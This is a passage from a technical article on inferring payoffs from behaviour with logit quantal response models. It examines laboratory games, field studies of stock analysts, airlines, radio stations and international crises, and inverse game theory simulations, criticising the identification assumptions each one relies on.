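The only Nash equilibrium is A3 and B3. Row never gains from playing A2 and loses 15 if Column plays B2, so most theories of sensible behavior predict that A2 will be rare. Logit QRE predicts the following frequencies for Row, with λ measured in the units of the table:

| λ | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
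| 0.2 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3% | 65% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Once λ is high enough to make A2 rare, the only other thing to explain is how Row divides its choices between A1 and A3. Haile and colleagues observe that, with the right λ, logit QRE can match almost any division in which A3 is at least as common as A1. Column's behavior adds little, because Column faces the same incentives under different labels.

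If subjects hardly ever play A2 and play A3 twice as often as A1, logit QRE will fit well, but so would many other models in which players choose better actions more often. Haile and colleagues recommend calculating which frequencies a model could produce in a particular game before treating a good fit as support for the model.

### Choices that contradict QRE

Goeree and García-Pola found much clearer evidence against QRE in another game with three actions, called R, B and Y. Both players have the same payoffs:

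| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Play B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Play Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Subjects chose B 88% of the time and each of the others 6%. No regular QRE in which both players behave alike can make B the most common choice:

1. Suppose B is the most common choice. Y then has a higher expected payoff than R, so players must choose Y more often than R.
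2. Y earns 20 more than B against an opponent who plays Y, and 20 less against one who plays R. Since Y is more common than R, Y has a higher expected payoff than B.
3. Players must then choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Given how often subjects chose each action, B and Y had almost exactly the same expected payoff. An economist who didn't know this might borrow the λ of 0.063 that fitted another of the games well. The log-odds of B over Y are ln(0.88/0.06) ≈ 2.69, so the economist would divide by λ and infer that B was worth about 43 tokens more than Y.

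In another game, the actions R and B were identical, but subjects chose R 65% of the time, B 29% and Y 6%. Any regular QRE predicts that subjects will choose identical actions equally often, and in this game it also predicts that they will choose Y more often than either R or B.

### Comparing choices with stated beliefs

Goeree and García-Pola also asked subjects in every round what they expected their opponent to do, and paid them for accuracy. In every game, subjects on average underestimated how often others would make the most common choice. In one game, 91% of choices were B, but subjects expected only 56% on average.

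If firms make similar mistakes, an economist who assumes correct beliefs will misestimate δ, as in the earlier example where A underestimated the changes in B's entry rate. However, stated beliefs are an imperfect measure of what players think. Someone unsure how to answer may give similar probabilities to every action, which would also make the average stated belief less extreme than actual behavior.

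Mistaken beliefs only partly explain why subjects chose B so often in the game where its expected payoff was no higher than Y's. On average, they expected their opponents to play R 25% of the time, B 52% and Y 23%. B is the best response to these average beliefs, but its expected payoff is only 0.4 tokens higher than Y's. With λ = 0.063, that difference would make B about 3% more common than Y, but B was about 15 times as common. Individual beliefs varied around the average, but only 54% of choices in this game were best responses to the subject's own stated beliefs.

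Across the 13 games, subjects chose the best action given their beliefs 64% of the time, the second-best 26% and the worst 11%. A noisy response to beliefs would produce broadly this pattern, though in one game subjects chose the worst action more often than the best.

Melo and colleagues also asked their subjects about their beliefs, without paying for accuracy. When they used these beliefs in their test of fixed noise, they rejected quantal response for 5 of 59 subjects in the Row role and 10 of 61 in the Column role. As in their other individual tests, these results only weakly support quantal response because each subject made so few choices. Still, the evidence against correct beliefs is stronger than the evidence against noisy responses.

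### From the laboratory to markets and conflicts

Payoffs are easier to recover in these experiments than in field studies. The researchers know every available action and know that all subjects in a given treatment face the same payoffs. In a field study of shops, payoffs may depend on foot traffic and other conditions missing from the data. Noti also had only one unknown payoff at a time, whereas in the field the whole table is usually unknown.

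Payoffs recovered outside the laboratory are not necessarily less accurate. Goeree and García-Pola's subjects earned about 27 Australian dollars each, and a company deciding whether to open a shop has far more reason to work out the best choice. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some students may have bid too much because they enjoyed winning, which is more likely to matter when little money is at stake. However, they caution that risk aversion may play a larger role in real markets.

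Salz and Vespa's subjects could collude only tacitly, while successful cartels, according to evidence they cite, usually depend on communication or payments between firms. Their finding that collusion caused only modest errors may therefore not apply to an industry whose managers meet regularly. They recommend judging the assumption case by case.

Laboratory payments cannot reproduce some of what people stand to gain or lose in armed conflict or wildlife poaching. An experiment can show how accurately a method recovers the payments in a game about poaching, but not how much a real poacher fears prison or whether the poacher's λ is similar to a student's.

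## Field studies in which payoffs are hidden

Field studies usually estimate choice frequencies first and then find the payoffs that best fit them, as described earlier. The estimates are credible only if whatever changed the rivals' behavior left the player's own payoffs unchanged.

| Study | Players and actions | Data | What varies the others' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajari and colleagues | Analysts rate technology stocks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | 12,719 ratings from 185 brokerages, 1998–2003 | A regulator's public criticism and the previous quarter's ratings |
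| Jeong | Low-cost carriers and other airlines decide whether to serve a route | 7,882 US routes, second quarter of 2010 | Each group's presence at the route's two airports |
| Sweeting | Music radio stations choose when to play commercials | Stations in 147 local markets | Commercials cluster at different times in different markets |

### Stock analysts and their peers

Analysts were slow to downgrade technology stocks after prices collapsed in 2000. Many people blamed conflicts of interest, because the analysts' employers wanted investment banking business from the companies the analysts rated. Bajari and colleagues consider another explanation, that analysts conform to one another. An analyst who makes the same mistake as everyone else may suffer little for it. Ratings are also relative, so a "hold" means something different when everyone else says "buy".

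Because ratings have a natural order, the study uses an ordered logit. It has one noise term per analyst instead of one per action:

ln[P(worse than k)/P(k or better)] = x + ηE − μₖ.

Here k is a rating, E is the average rating the analyst expects from others, and x collects influences such as the stock, the quarter and banking ties. The μₖ are cut points between ratings. The parameter η measures the strength of peer influence and plays the role of δ in the entry game. With two analysts and five ratings, a full payoff table would have 20 payoff differences per analyst, so using one number to summarize the strategic effects is a strong restriction.

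The estimates of η run from about 1.8 to 2.3, so if an analyst expects the average rating to worsen by one point, the odds of giving a rating worse than any particular level rise six- to tenfold. Banking ties seem to matter much less. An analyst whose employer did banking business with the company rated it only about 0.08 points better, and the difference was not statistically significant once the model allowed for differences between stocks and quarters. Even that difference may not reflect bias, because companies may hire banks that already think well of them.

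To separate the pull of peers from other influences, Bajari and colleagues rely on exclusion restrictions. One concerns variables specific to each brokerage. The amount of banking business that Merrill Lynch does, they argue, should not directly affect the ratings of an analyst at Goldman Sachs. But when they estimate η, they list three other variables as excluded from payoffs:

- whether the rating came after June 2001, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began criticizing the industry in public;
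- that period combined with the share of a stock's analysts who worked for investment banks;
- the stock's average rating in the previous quarter.

The before-and-after comparison adds nothing once the model includes a separate effect for every quarter, because those effects absorb any change common to all stocks. The estimate then depends on the other two variables.

Last quarter's ratings are a doubtful choice because good news about a company can last for months and improve its ratings in both quarters, even if analysts ignore each other. An analyst who rarely revises ratings will also tend to match last quarter's average. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge the concern and respond that they can control for stock and quarter effects, but those controls do not capture news about one company in one period.

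### Did the regulator change payoffs?

Bajari and colleagues treat Spitzer's criticism as moving analysts from one equilibrium to another, in which ratings were harsher, without changing their payoffs. They argue that there was little investment banking work after June 2001, so analysts could hardly be accused of conflicts of interest over new ratings.

This is the weakest assumption in the study. An analyst who fears an investigation has a reason to avoid generous ratings whatever other analysts do. That fear would probably be strongest at investment banks, so the criticism could directly affect stocks with many bank analysts more than others. The lack of banking work also changed payoffs by removing a reward for pleasing companies. Bajari and colleagues themselves suggest that large settlements and damaged reputations may have made analysts more conservative.

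We can work out what the study would find if the assumption were completely wrong:

1. Suppose analysts ignore each other, and the criticism raises every analyst's log-odds of giving a worse rating by 0.1.
2. With the study's estimated cut points and an average rating of 2.2, as in the data, the average rises by about 0.045 points.
3. An economist who rules out a direct effect attributes the whole change in log-odds to peers and estimates η as 0.1/0.045 ≈ 2.2.

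A variable that directly affects all of a stock's analysts equally will give an estimate near 2.2 whatever the true peer influence η is, because the spread of the ratings determines how far the average rating moves for a given change in log-odds. The reported estimates of 1.8 to 2.3 are therefore close to what the study would have found if its exclusion restrictions had failed and peers had no influence. The study would also have found them if the restrictions held and η was about 2, so we cannot tell from the estimates alone which is right.

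The 2005 draft also includes a preliminary simulation of two analysts, with η = 1.96. The simulated game has two equilibria in the first quarter of 2000 and one in the first quarter of 2003. The number fell because the estimated quarter effects changed the model's payoffs between the two dates. If the criticism had only led analysts to switch equilibria, both would still exist in 2003.

The reported equilibrium for 2003 is also implausible, since it has analysts giving the worst rating, a 5, 96% of the time. It does not solve the equations in the draft, because at the stated parameter values even an analyst who was certain that the other analyst would give a 5 would give a 5 only 74% of the time. Solving the equations gives a single equilibrium at each date, with an average rating of about 1.7 in 2000 and 2.5 in 2003.

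In this corrected simulation, a small change in payoffs worsens ratings by 0.8 points. If analysts had kept expecting each other's ratings to average 1.7, the change in the quarter effects would have worsened ratings by only about 0.1 points. The rest comes from analysts reacting to each other. Harsher ratings after 2001 are therefore not evidence that analysts switched between equilibria.

### Airlines that pay to learn about their profits

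Jeong's study of airlines is closer to the entry game. It treats ten low-cost carriers, including Southwest and JetBlue, as one player and all other airlines as the second. A player enters a route if at least one of its airlines serves that route. Both players served 16% of the routes, low-cost carriers alone served 7%, other airlines alone served 61%, and neither player served 15%.

Earlier sections interpreted payoff noise as error or private information. Jeong offers another interpretation, in which an airline does not know its own profit from a route when it decides whether to enter. The airline can learn more by studying demand, airport capacity and local regulations, but more precise information costs more.

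The cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces the airline's uncertainty, measured by entropy. In one of Jeong's examples, market conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. A signal that is right 80% of the time reduces uncertainty by 0.193 units, and one that is right 60% of the time reduces it by 0.020. The more accurate signal therefore costs almost ten times as much.

An airline that weighs this cost against its expected profits makes choices that follow a logit-like rule, a result Jeong takes from work by Matějka and McKay. If v is the expected payoff from entering given the route's actual conditions, and p is the airline's average probability of entering before it learns anything about them, then

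log-odds of entering = ln[p/(1 − p)] + λv.

The unit cost of information is 1/λ. Suppose entering a route is equally likely to gain or lose 1. With λ = 1, the airline enters 73% of the good routes and 27% of the bad ones. If information costs half as much, so that λ = 2, it enters 88% of the good routes and 12% of the bad ones. The airline makes the remaining mistakes only because avoiding them would cost more than it is worth.

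As in the standard logit model, the data identify payoffs and information costs only up to scale. The airline's choices would not change if all payoffs, the uncertainty about them, and the unit cost of information doubled, so the economist can set one of these quantities to 1.

Jeong sets two parameters to 1, the unit cost of information and the standard deviation of the profit uncertainty. This is a substantive assumption because their ratio affects behavior. With both at 1, an airline's entry rate rises from 0% to 100% as its average payoff from entering rises from −0.5 to 0.5. If the unit cost of information were half as large, the average payoff would have to rise from −1 to 1 to produce the same change, so the same entry rates would imply different payoffs.

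### What the airline estimates show

To identify the strategic effects, Jeong assumes that an airline's presence affects only its own payoff. Presence is the share of an airport's routes that the airline serves, averaged over the two airports, and Jeong uses the highest figure in each group. That figure averages about 4% for low-cost carriers and 35% for other airlines.

Jeong notes that a large presence may deter rivals from entering. This is consistent with the exclusion restriction if rivals stay away only because they expect the airline to enter. But if a large presence also helps the airline win passengers from a rival once both serve the route, it directly lowers the rival's payoff. Presence also reflects earlier entry decisions. If an airport has advantages that the data omit, airlines may already serve many routes from it and be more likely to enter the route in question.

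The estimated effect of low-cost carriers on other airlines is −0.196, with a standard error of 0.052. The estimated effect of other airlines on low-cost carriers is −0.030, with a standard error of 0.065, so the data do not show whether this effect exists.

Jeong also estimates that low-cost carriers acquire an average of 0.036 units of information, compared with 0.054 for other airlines, and suggests that this difference reflects the low-cost carriers' focus on keeping costs down. However, the model assumes that both groups face the same cost per unit of information and the same uncertainty, so the difference can only come from their expected payoffs, which Jeong infers from their entry decisions.

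In the model, an airline learns most when the decision is close and little when the answer is nearly obvious. Differences in presence move the expected payoffs of low-cost carriers more than twice as much as those of other airlines, so low-cost carriers face more routes where the answer is nearly obvious. They would seem to acquire less information even if they had no particular interest in saving money on research. Some of the estimated amounts of information are negative, which is impossible, and Jeong attributes this to numerical approximation.

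Jeong compares the information-cost model with a standard one in which airlines know their own profits. The information-cost model fits better, with a log-likelihood of −5,839 compared with −5,987. But the comparison gives it an advantage, because the information-cost model predicts a group's entry rate on a route using a flexible first-step estimate of that same rate, while the standard model needs only an estimate of the rival's rate.

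Even a fair comparison of the two models could not show that airlines acquire information. In both models, an airline's entry rate rises with its average payoff from entering, and only the shape of the curve differs. An ordinary private-information model would produce exactly the same entry rates as Jeong's if its noise had a suitable distribution bounded between −0.5 and 0.5.

The choice of model affects the estimated payoffs. In the information-cost model, entry by low-cost carriers hurts other airlines as much as losing 7.8 percentage points of presence, compared with 3.4 points in the standard model. These figures are ratios of payoffs within each model, so payoff units do not explain the difference.

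### Radio stations that want to coordinate

Many listeners change stations when commercials begin. Switching doesn't help if the other stations are playing commercials too, so a station may prefer to take its breaks when its competitors do. In the entry game's terms, the strategic effect is then positive.

*Coordination games, multiple equilibria and the timing of radio commercials*, an earlier version of Sweeting's study, found that commercials cluster at different times in different markets during drivetime, when many people commute. Sweeting treats these clusters as different equilibria of the same game and uses the differences to help identify the incentive to coordinate. The published study concludes that stations want to play commercials at the same time, although their coordination is far from perfect.

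The weak point is the assumption that the clusters are different equilibria, because local conditions could produce the same pattern, as foot traffic could in the restaurant example. For instance, a popular traffic report at ten to the hour might make every station in one city delay its break.

### Crises between states

In all these studies, players choose without seeing each other's current decisions. Political scientists, including Curtis Signorino in 1999 and Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz in 2003, have instead modeled international crises in which states move in turn. The order of moves changes which payoffs researchers can recover.

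Suppose a challenger decides whether to threaten a target. If it does, the target concedes or resists. If the target resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Assume that all choices follow the logit rule with λ = 1, that the target resists half of all threats, and that the challenger fights 40% of the time when the target resists.

The challenger's last decision is the easiest to interpret, because the challenger no longer has to predict what the target will do. Its log-odds of fighting are ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, so fighting is worth 0.41 less to it than backing down. This inference requires no exclusion restriction.

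The target has to predict the challenger's last move. If conceding is worth zero to the target, its 50% rate of resistance implies

0.4 × (payoff from war) + 0.6 × (payoff if the challenger backs down) = 0.

This equation has the same form as A's in the entry game, so the researcher again needs a second situation, here one in which the challenger fights at a different rate. The target's payoff from never being threatened does not appear in the equation, because the target chooses only after the threat has occurred. The researcher therefore can't infer from the target's choices in these crises how strongly it would have preferred to avoid the threat.

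To explain the original threat, the researcher must work out how much the challenger expected to gain from reaching its own last decision. If the payoff from backing down is set at zero and the noise is error, reaching that decision is worth 0.4 × (−0.41) ≈ −0.16. If the noise is private information that arrives just before the decision, the challenger can fight only when doing so looks worthwhile, and reaching the decision is worth ln(1 + e^(−0.41)) ≈ 0.51. The two interpretations give the same recovered payoff differences in a simultaneous game, but here they imply different values for the challenger's payoff from leaving the target alone.

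The calculation changes again if the challenger knows from the start how willing it is to fight. States that make threats would then tend to be the more willing ones, and the target would take this into account. The 40% would describe only challengers that had made a threat and met resistance.

Late decisions are also rare. Suppose the data contain 1,000 opportunities to make a threat, and challengers make one 5% of the time. If only 25 of those 50 threats lead to the last decision, the log-odds of the challenger's choice there have a standard error of 0.41. The researcher could not even tell whether the challenger prefers fighting to backing down.

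### Checking the estimates

Researchers can check their assumptions and estimates against data on revenue or prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the farmland resale prices described earlier to reject the cost restrictions in a study of land use. Bajari and colleagues do not compare their estimates with analysts' pay, and Jeong does not compare the airline estimates with profits.

The ticket survey behind Jeong's data also records fares, so a partial check should be possible for airlines. An economist could estimate how much revenue other airlines lose on a route when low-cost carriers enter, and how much they lose when their own presence falls. The ratio of these losses could help show whether 7.8 or 3.4 percentage points is closer to the truth. The check would be only partial because costs may change along with revenue, and because airlines earn revenue only on the routes they enter,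 which may be better than average in ways the data do not show.

Another check is to predict behavior after conditions change. Southwest's purchase of AirTran in 2011, a year after the period in Jeong's data, can't provide this test because Jeong already treats the two airlines as part of one player. Jeong mentions a similar dataset from 2023, which could provide a broader test. An economist could estimate payoffs from the 2010 data, combine them with market sizes and airport presence in 2023, and compare predicted and actual entry rates. If the predictions failed, the economist would still have to work out whether the original estimates were wrong or payoffs had changed over 13 years.

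Spitzer's intervention might have provided a similar test in the study of analysts. Bajari and colleagues could have estimated η from ratings before it and tried to predict how ratings would change. But they use the intervention to estimate η, so it is not an independent test of the result.

The radio research comes closest to a check using a different source of identification. *Coordination, Differentiation and the Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2006) examines how much commercials overlap in markets with different characteristics, such as the number of stations. In a simple model, this relationship depends on whether stations want to coordinate or to avoid each other. Data on 1,094 stations supported coordination, as did the later study based on multiple equilibria. The agreement makes the positive sign of the strategic effect more credible, but it is weaker evidence about the effect's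 size.

Agreement between two estimates is much less reassuring when both methods would fail in the same way. Bajari and colleagues got nearly identical estimates of η with a more flexible method of predicting the average rating, but both versions relied on the same exclusion restrictions. Estimating η separately from last quarter's ratings and from the effect of Spitzer's criticism on stocks with many bank analysts might not help either, because both estimates would be about 2.2 if each variable directly affected all of a stock's analysts equally.

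## Computer simulations of payoff recovery

Field researchers can rarely compare a recovered payoff with the true one. Computer scientists make this comparison possible by inventing a game, calculating how logit players would behave in it, and trying to recover the payoffs from that behavior. They call the recovery task inverse game theory because game theorists usually predict behavior from payoffs.

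Some of this work assumes Nash play, which reveals little about payoffs. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that a payoff table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium, since a player who always earns zero never gains by switching. Under the logit response, that table is compatible with the data only if players choose each of their actions equally often.

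### Zero-sum games with known features

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games in which each player values being unpredictable as well as winning. They measure unpredictability by entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A player who maximizes the expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy follows the logit rule:

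1. At the best mix of actions, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires U(a) − (1/λ) ln p(a) to be the same for every action.
2. Rearranging gives ln p(a) − ln p(b) = λ[U(a) − U(b)].

When both players do this, the result is a logit QRE. A zero-sum game has only one, so the researcher doesn't risk pooling data from several equilibria of the same game.

The zero-sum restriction still leaves too many unknowns, as an earlier section showed. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features:

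Q(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b).

Here Q is the first player's payoff when the players choose a and b. The researcher knows the features φ and has to find the weights θ. If the players have m and n actions, their log-odds give m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. When λ is known, the weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are linearly independent.

For example, suppose a penalty kicker gains θ₁ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, and θ₂ for shooting left, which is the kicker's stronger side. The kicker shoots left with probability p, and the goalkeeper dives to that same side with probability q. With λ = 1, the equations are:

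ln[p/(1 − p)] = (1 − 2q)θ₁ + θ₂

ln[q/(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)θ₁

If p and q are both 0.6, the second equation gives θ₁ ≈ 2.03, and the first then gives θ₂ ≈ 0.81. But if the kicker has no stronger side, θ₂ is zero and both players choose left half the time. The second equation becomes 0 = 0, so θ₁ could be anything. The rank therefore depends on how the players behave as well as on which features the researcher chooses.

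With real data, the researcher estimates the choice probabilities from observed frequencies, then finds the weights by least squares. These estimates appear on both sides of the equations, which adds to the error. After 400 kicks, the standard error of θ₁ in this example is about 0.71.

Liao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the whole payoff table is at most a constant times

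[m² + n² + (m + n) ln(1/δ)]/N,

where N is the number of observations and δ is a small probability, not the strategic effect. Four times as much data halves the error. Doubling both players' numbers of actions takes roughly four times as much data to keep the same guarantee. The constant can be large if the equations are nearly dependent or if some actions are rare.

### Matching behavior without recovering payoffs

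Liao and colleagues tested the method on two invented games, using samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations and repeating the test 100 times at each sample size. In the first game, one player had four actions and the other had six, which gave eight equations for two weights. The errors shrank at close to the predicted rate.

In the second game, each player had six actions and the payoffs had six weights. The ten equations would have been enough to determine the weights if six of them had been independent, but fewer than six were, so the rank condition failed. As the sample grew, the behavior implied by the estimated payoffs approached the true behavior, but the estimated payoffs did not reliably approach the true ones.

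A researcher who checked only the predicted choice frequencies would have thought the method had worked. The mistake would matter if the game changed. Suppose the kicker has no stronger side, so both players choose left half the time whatever θ₁ is. The goalkeeper's club then agrees to pay the kicker's club a bonus of 1 for every shot to the left. The kicker will now shoot left 69% of the time if θ₁ is 1, but only 51% of the time if θ₁ is 10, because a predictable kicker then has much more to lose.

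When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate a set of possible weights. The set contains every θ that comes close enough to solving the equations and whose length, √(θ₁² + … + θ_d²), is below a chosen limit. The researcher requires a closer fit as the sample grows, and the estimated set converges to the set of weights that fit the true probabilities. The set would be unbounded without the limit on length, so the limit is a substantive assumption about how large payoffs can be.

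Liao and colleagues also suggest choosing the shortest θ in the set when the analyst needs a single answer. This makes the answer stable but not necessarily accurate. For the kicker with no stronger side, the shortest θ is zero, which would mean that neither player cares whether the kicker scores.

### When the temperature is unknown

Liao and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the precision λ. Virk and colleagues instead estimate the temperature, τ = 1/λ, together with the weights. Choices reveal only the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so they assume that the researcher knows the length of the weight vector, also called its norm. Their method has three steps:

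1. Solve the equations by least squares as if τ were 1. This gives an estimate of θ/τ.
2. Divide the known norm by the length of that estimate to get τ.
3. Multiply the estimate from the first step by τ to get θ.

In the penalty example, the first step gives the vector (2.03, 0.81), which has length 2.18. If the true weight vector has length 1, the temperature is 1/2.18 ≈ 0.46 and the weights are 0.93 and 0.37.

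Virk and colleagues tested the method on games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations. The true temperature was 2 and the true norm was 1. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true weights over 50 trials.

| What the researcher assumes | Average error |
|---|---|
| Norm of 1, temperature unknown | 0.124 |
| Temperature of 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
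| Temperature of 1 (wrong) | 0.503 |
| Temperature of 4 (wrong) | 1.045 |

The last two errors come almost entirely from assuming the wrong temperature, and the rest is sampling error. Using half the true temperature halves every weight, which gives an error of 0.5 because the true weight vector has length 1. Using twice the true temperature doubles every weight, which gives an error of 1.

The method did slightly better without the temperature than the standard method did with it, because it was given the norm of the weight vector and the standard method was not. Fixing the norm removes any error in the vector's length, leaving errors in four directions instead of five. If errors were equally large in every direction, this would reduce 0.140 to 0.140 × √(4/5) ≈ 0.125, almost exactly the reported figure.

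The method therefore requires the researcher to know the norm instead of the temperature, and the norm may be no easier to obtain. It combines every weight in the payoff function, and it changes if the researcher measures a feature in meters instead of feet. A researcher might learn from a firm's accounts what one outcome is worth, but not the norm of all the weights.

If the assumed norm is wrong, only the direction of the estimated weight vector is right. The researcher learns that θ₁ is 2.5 times θ₂ but not how large either is. Virk and colleagues checked this in games with 20 actions per player by assuming norms from one tenth to ten times the true value. The error in direction stayed low throughout, while the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the norm.

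The paper's theorem lists two conditions for a unique answer, that the matrix has full rank and that the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The second condition is unnecessary. With full rank, the log-odds can all be zero only if the weight vector is zero, and the assumption that its norm is positive already rules that out.

### Games with several stages

Both papers extend their methods to Markov games, in which the players' current actions affect the situation, or state, they face next. Choices then reveal the sum of the current reward and the value of what follows, so the researcher has to separate the two.

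Firm A's 75% entry rate implies that entering is worth 1.10 more than staying out. Suppose that entering this year also gives A an advantage worth 1 next year, because it won't have to pay the cost of entry again. If A's discount factor, the weight it puts on next year's payoffs, is 0.9, the payoff difference this year is only 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20. If the discount factor is 0.5, the difference this year is 0.60.

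The researcher must also know how likely each state is to follow the current one. If the market has a 20% chance of disappearing before next year, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a current payoff difference of 1.10 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38.

Liao and colleagues consider games with a fixed number of stages and work backward. In the last stage, choices depend only on current rewards. The researcher uses these rewards to calculate what reaching each state in the last stage is worth, subtracts that value from the payoffs recovered for the stage before, and repeats this back to the first stage. Mistakes about later stages carry over to earlier ones, which is why the paper's condition for unique rewards requires full rank at the current stage and every later one.

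However, this condition conflicts with another of the paper's assumptions:

1. The paper assumes that the probability of moving to each state is a weighted sum of the same d features that determine rewards.
2. These probabilities always add up to 1. Adding up their weights therefore gives a combination of features that equals 1 in every state, whatever the players do.
3. As a reward, this combination is a flat payment from one player to the other. It affects no choice, so it drops out of all the log-odds equations.
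4. The matrix can therefore have a rank of at most d − 1.

At best, choices can determine the rewards at each stage up to a constant. A limit on the length of the weight vector may narrow the range of possible constants, but the data cannot distinguish between those that remain.

The paper's simulation has six stages, four states, five actions per player and two features. The table shows the average errors over 100 repetitions.

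| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as the sample grows. The results for rewards in the table do not clearly support this. Ten times as much data should reduce the errors in both behavior and rewards by a factor of about 3.2. The error in behavior falls by a factor of 2.9, but the error in rewards falls by a factor of only 1.7. A curve that levels off at about 1.3 passes within 0.01 of all four reward errors. A flat payment that the method cannot recover would produce this pattern, although other approximations in the method could also contribute.

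Virk and colleagues assume that the sum of current reward and future value is a weighted sum of features, rather than that transition probabilities depend on the features. They also assume that the matrix has full rank, which rules out a combination of features equal to a flat payment. This assumption, not the players' choices, then determines the level of the recovered rewards. The norm that the researcher must know now describes current rewards and future values together, so it is even harder to learn from outside evidence.

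Virk and colleagues tested the method on games with eight states, five actions per player, six features and a known discount factor of 0.9. The error in the rewards shrank at close to the expected rate, and estimating the transition probabilities from the same data made little difference. But the simulation satisfied the main assumption by construction, because they first chose total values that were a weighted sum of the features and then calculated which current rewards would produce them. If they had started with simple rewards, the total values would not generally have had this form.

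The simulation also drew the same number of observations from every state. In actual play, the players' choices determine which states occur, and some may be very rare. Liao and colleagues address this by assuming that choice probabilities follow a common formula across states, so that data from common states help estimate behavior in rare ones. They measure the reward error as an average that gives rare states little weight. This measure is reasonable for predicting ordinary play, but not for predicting the effects of a policy that would make a rare state common.

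### When the discount factor is unknown

Virk and colleagues give their method the true discount factor. Hao and colleagues explain that researchers cannot identify it from choices alone in field studies. Most researchers set it between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

An assumption about payoffs can supply the missing information. Suppose A's log-odds of entering are 1.10 in markets where entry brings an advantage worth 1 next year, and 0.70 in markets where the advantage is worth 0.5. If the current payoff difference is the same in both, the discount factor β must satisfy

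1.10 − β = 0.70 − 0.5β,

so β = 0.8 and the current payoff difference is 0.30. In a complete model, next year's advantage also depends on β. The equation then becomes a polynomial, which may have several solutions.

Hao and colleagues illustrate this with three firms whose discount factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The economist does not know what the firms recover by selling their assets when they leave the market. Hao and colleagues add the assumption that a firm's payoff depends on how many rivals are active but not on which ones. This gives ten equations for the first firm, and 0.8 is the only discount factor from 0 up to 1 that satisfies all ten.

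Even so, the firm's payoffs are not identified, because the equations have a rank of 47 and there are 48 expected payoffs to find. An economist may therefore be able to learn how patient a firm is without learning what it earns. Assuming that the value of a firm's assets is proportional to market size supplies the missing equation.

These calculations use exact choice probabilities, so they don't show how well the method would work with a limited sample. Hao and colleagues also apply their approach to real data on Iowa farmers choosing between corn and soybeans, though each farmer faces a decision problem rather than a game. They assume that planting corn two years in a row pays at least as well when market conditions favor corn as when they don't. Under this assumption, the discount factor for farmers who sometimes rotate their crops lies between 0.681 and 0.848.

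That range depends on the estimated probabilities of moving between good and bad market conditions, which come from only 16 year-to-year changes. When Hao and colleagues estimated these probabilities without a small-sample correction, the range became 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap the original range.

### From generated play to real play

Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues both calculate a logit QRE and draw their data from it. Such simulations can reveal mistakes in the algebra or the code, and they show how quickly estimates improve when the model is true. In single-stage games, for example, Virk and colleagues found that their errors shrank in proportion to about N^(−0.49), close to the theoretical rate of N^(−0.5). But these results are not evidence that people respond to payoffs by the logit rule.

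The simulations also made log-odds unusually easy to estimate, because the simulated players chose every action fairly often. With the payoffs and temperature that Virk and colleagues used in their ten-action games, most actions should occur between about 7% and 14% of the time, so even a rare action would appear hundreds of times in 10,000 observations. People often spread their choices much less evenly, as in the laboratory game where subjects chose one of three actions 88% of the time, and rare actions make log-odds much harder to estimate.

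The researcher also has to choose the right features. In the penalty example, suppose a researcher thinks that the second feature is the side the goalkeeper dives to and not the side the kicker shoots to. The equations become:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = (1 − 2q)θ₁

ln[q/(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)θ₁ − θ₂

When both players choose left 60% of the time, the solution is θ₁ ≈ −2.03 and θ₂ ≈ −0.81. These values fit the frequencies exactly, but they imply that the kicker does better when the goalkeeper dives to the side of the kick. Anyone who knows football would spot the error, but a researcher studying a less familiar game might believe the result.

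Virk and colleagues tested a milder mistake by leaving out one of five features. The predicted behavior stayed fairly close to the true behavior, and the estimated weights moved toward the best approximation that the other four features allowed. However, they had generated the features as independent random numbers, so the missing feature was not systematically related to the others. In real markets, features are often correlated. If large towns also have high rents and the researcher leaves out rent, the estimated weight on town size will partly reflect rent.

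Having more equations than weights allows a partial check. A game with ten actions per player and five features gives 18 equations for five weights. If the features and the logit rule are both right, one set of weights should satisfy all 18 equations apart from sampling error. A clear failure would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The penalty example has two equations and two weights, so this check is impossible there.

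Players may also respond to their opponent's last action rather than to average behavior. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) includes a method for logit responses of this kind, and applies its methods to artificial data and a traffic simulation. In the entry game, suppose A's true payoffs are m = 2.3 and δ = −2, and A responds to whether B entered in the previous period. If B enters 60% of the time in one group of markets and 20% in another, A will enter 71% of the time in the first group and 84% in the second. An economist who assumed logit QRE would estimate m ≈ 2.07 and δ ≈ −1.97, so the base payoff would be about 10% too low but the strategic effect nearly right.

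Noti's study of laboratory games, described earlier, is a more demanding test because real people made the choices. Even in that study, only one payoff was unknown at a time.

Software agents could provide an intermediate test between simulated equilibrium and human play. Virk and colleagues note that programmers often reward agents for keeping their choices random during training, the behavior that the entropy term describes. The programmer knows the true rewards and the temperature, so a researcher could compare them with estimates from the agents' choices. The agents might still not play a logit QRE, because training can stop before they fully adjust to each other.
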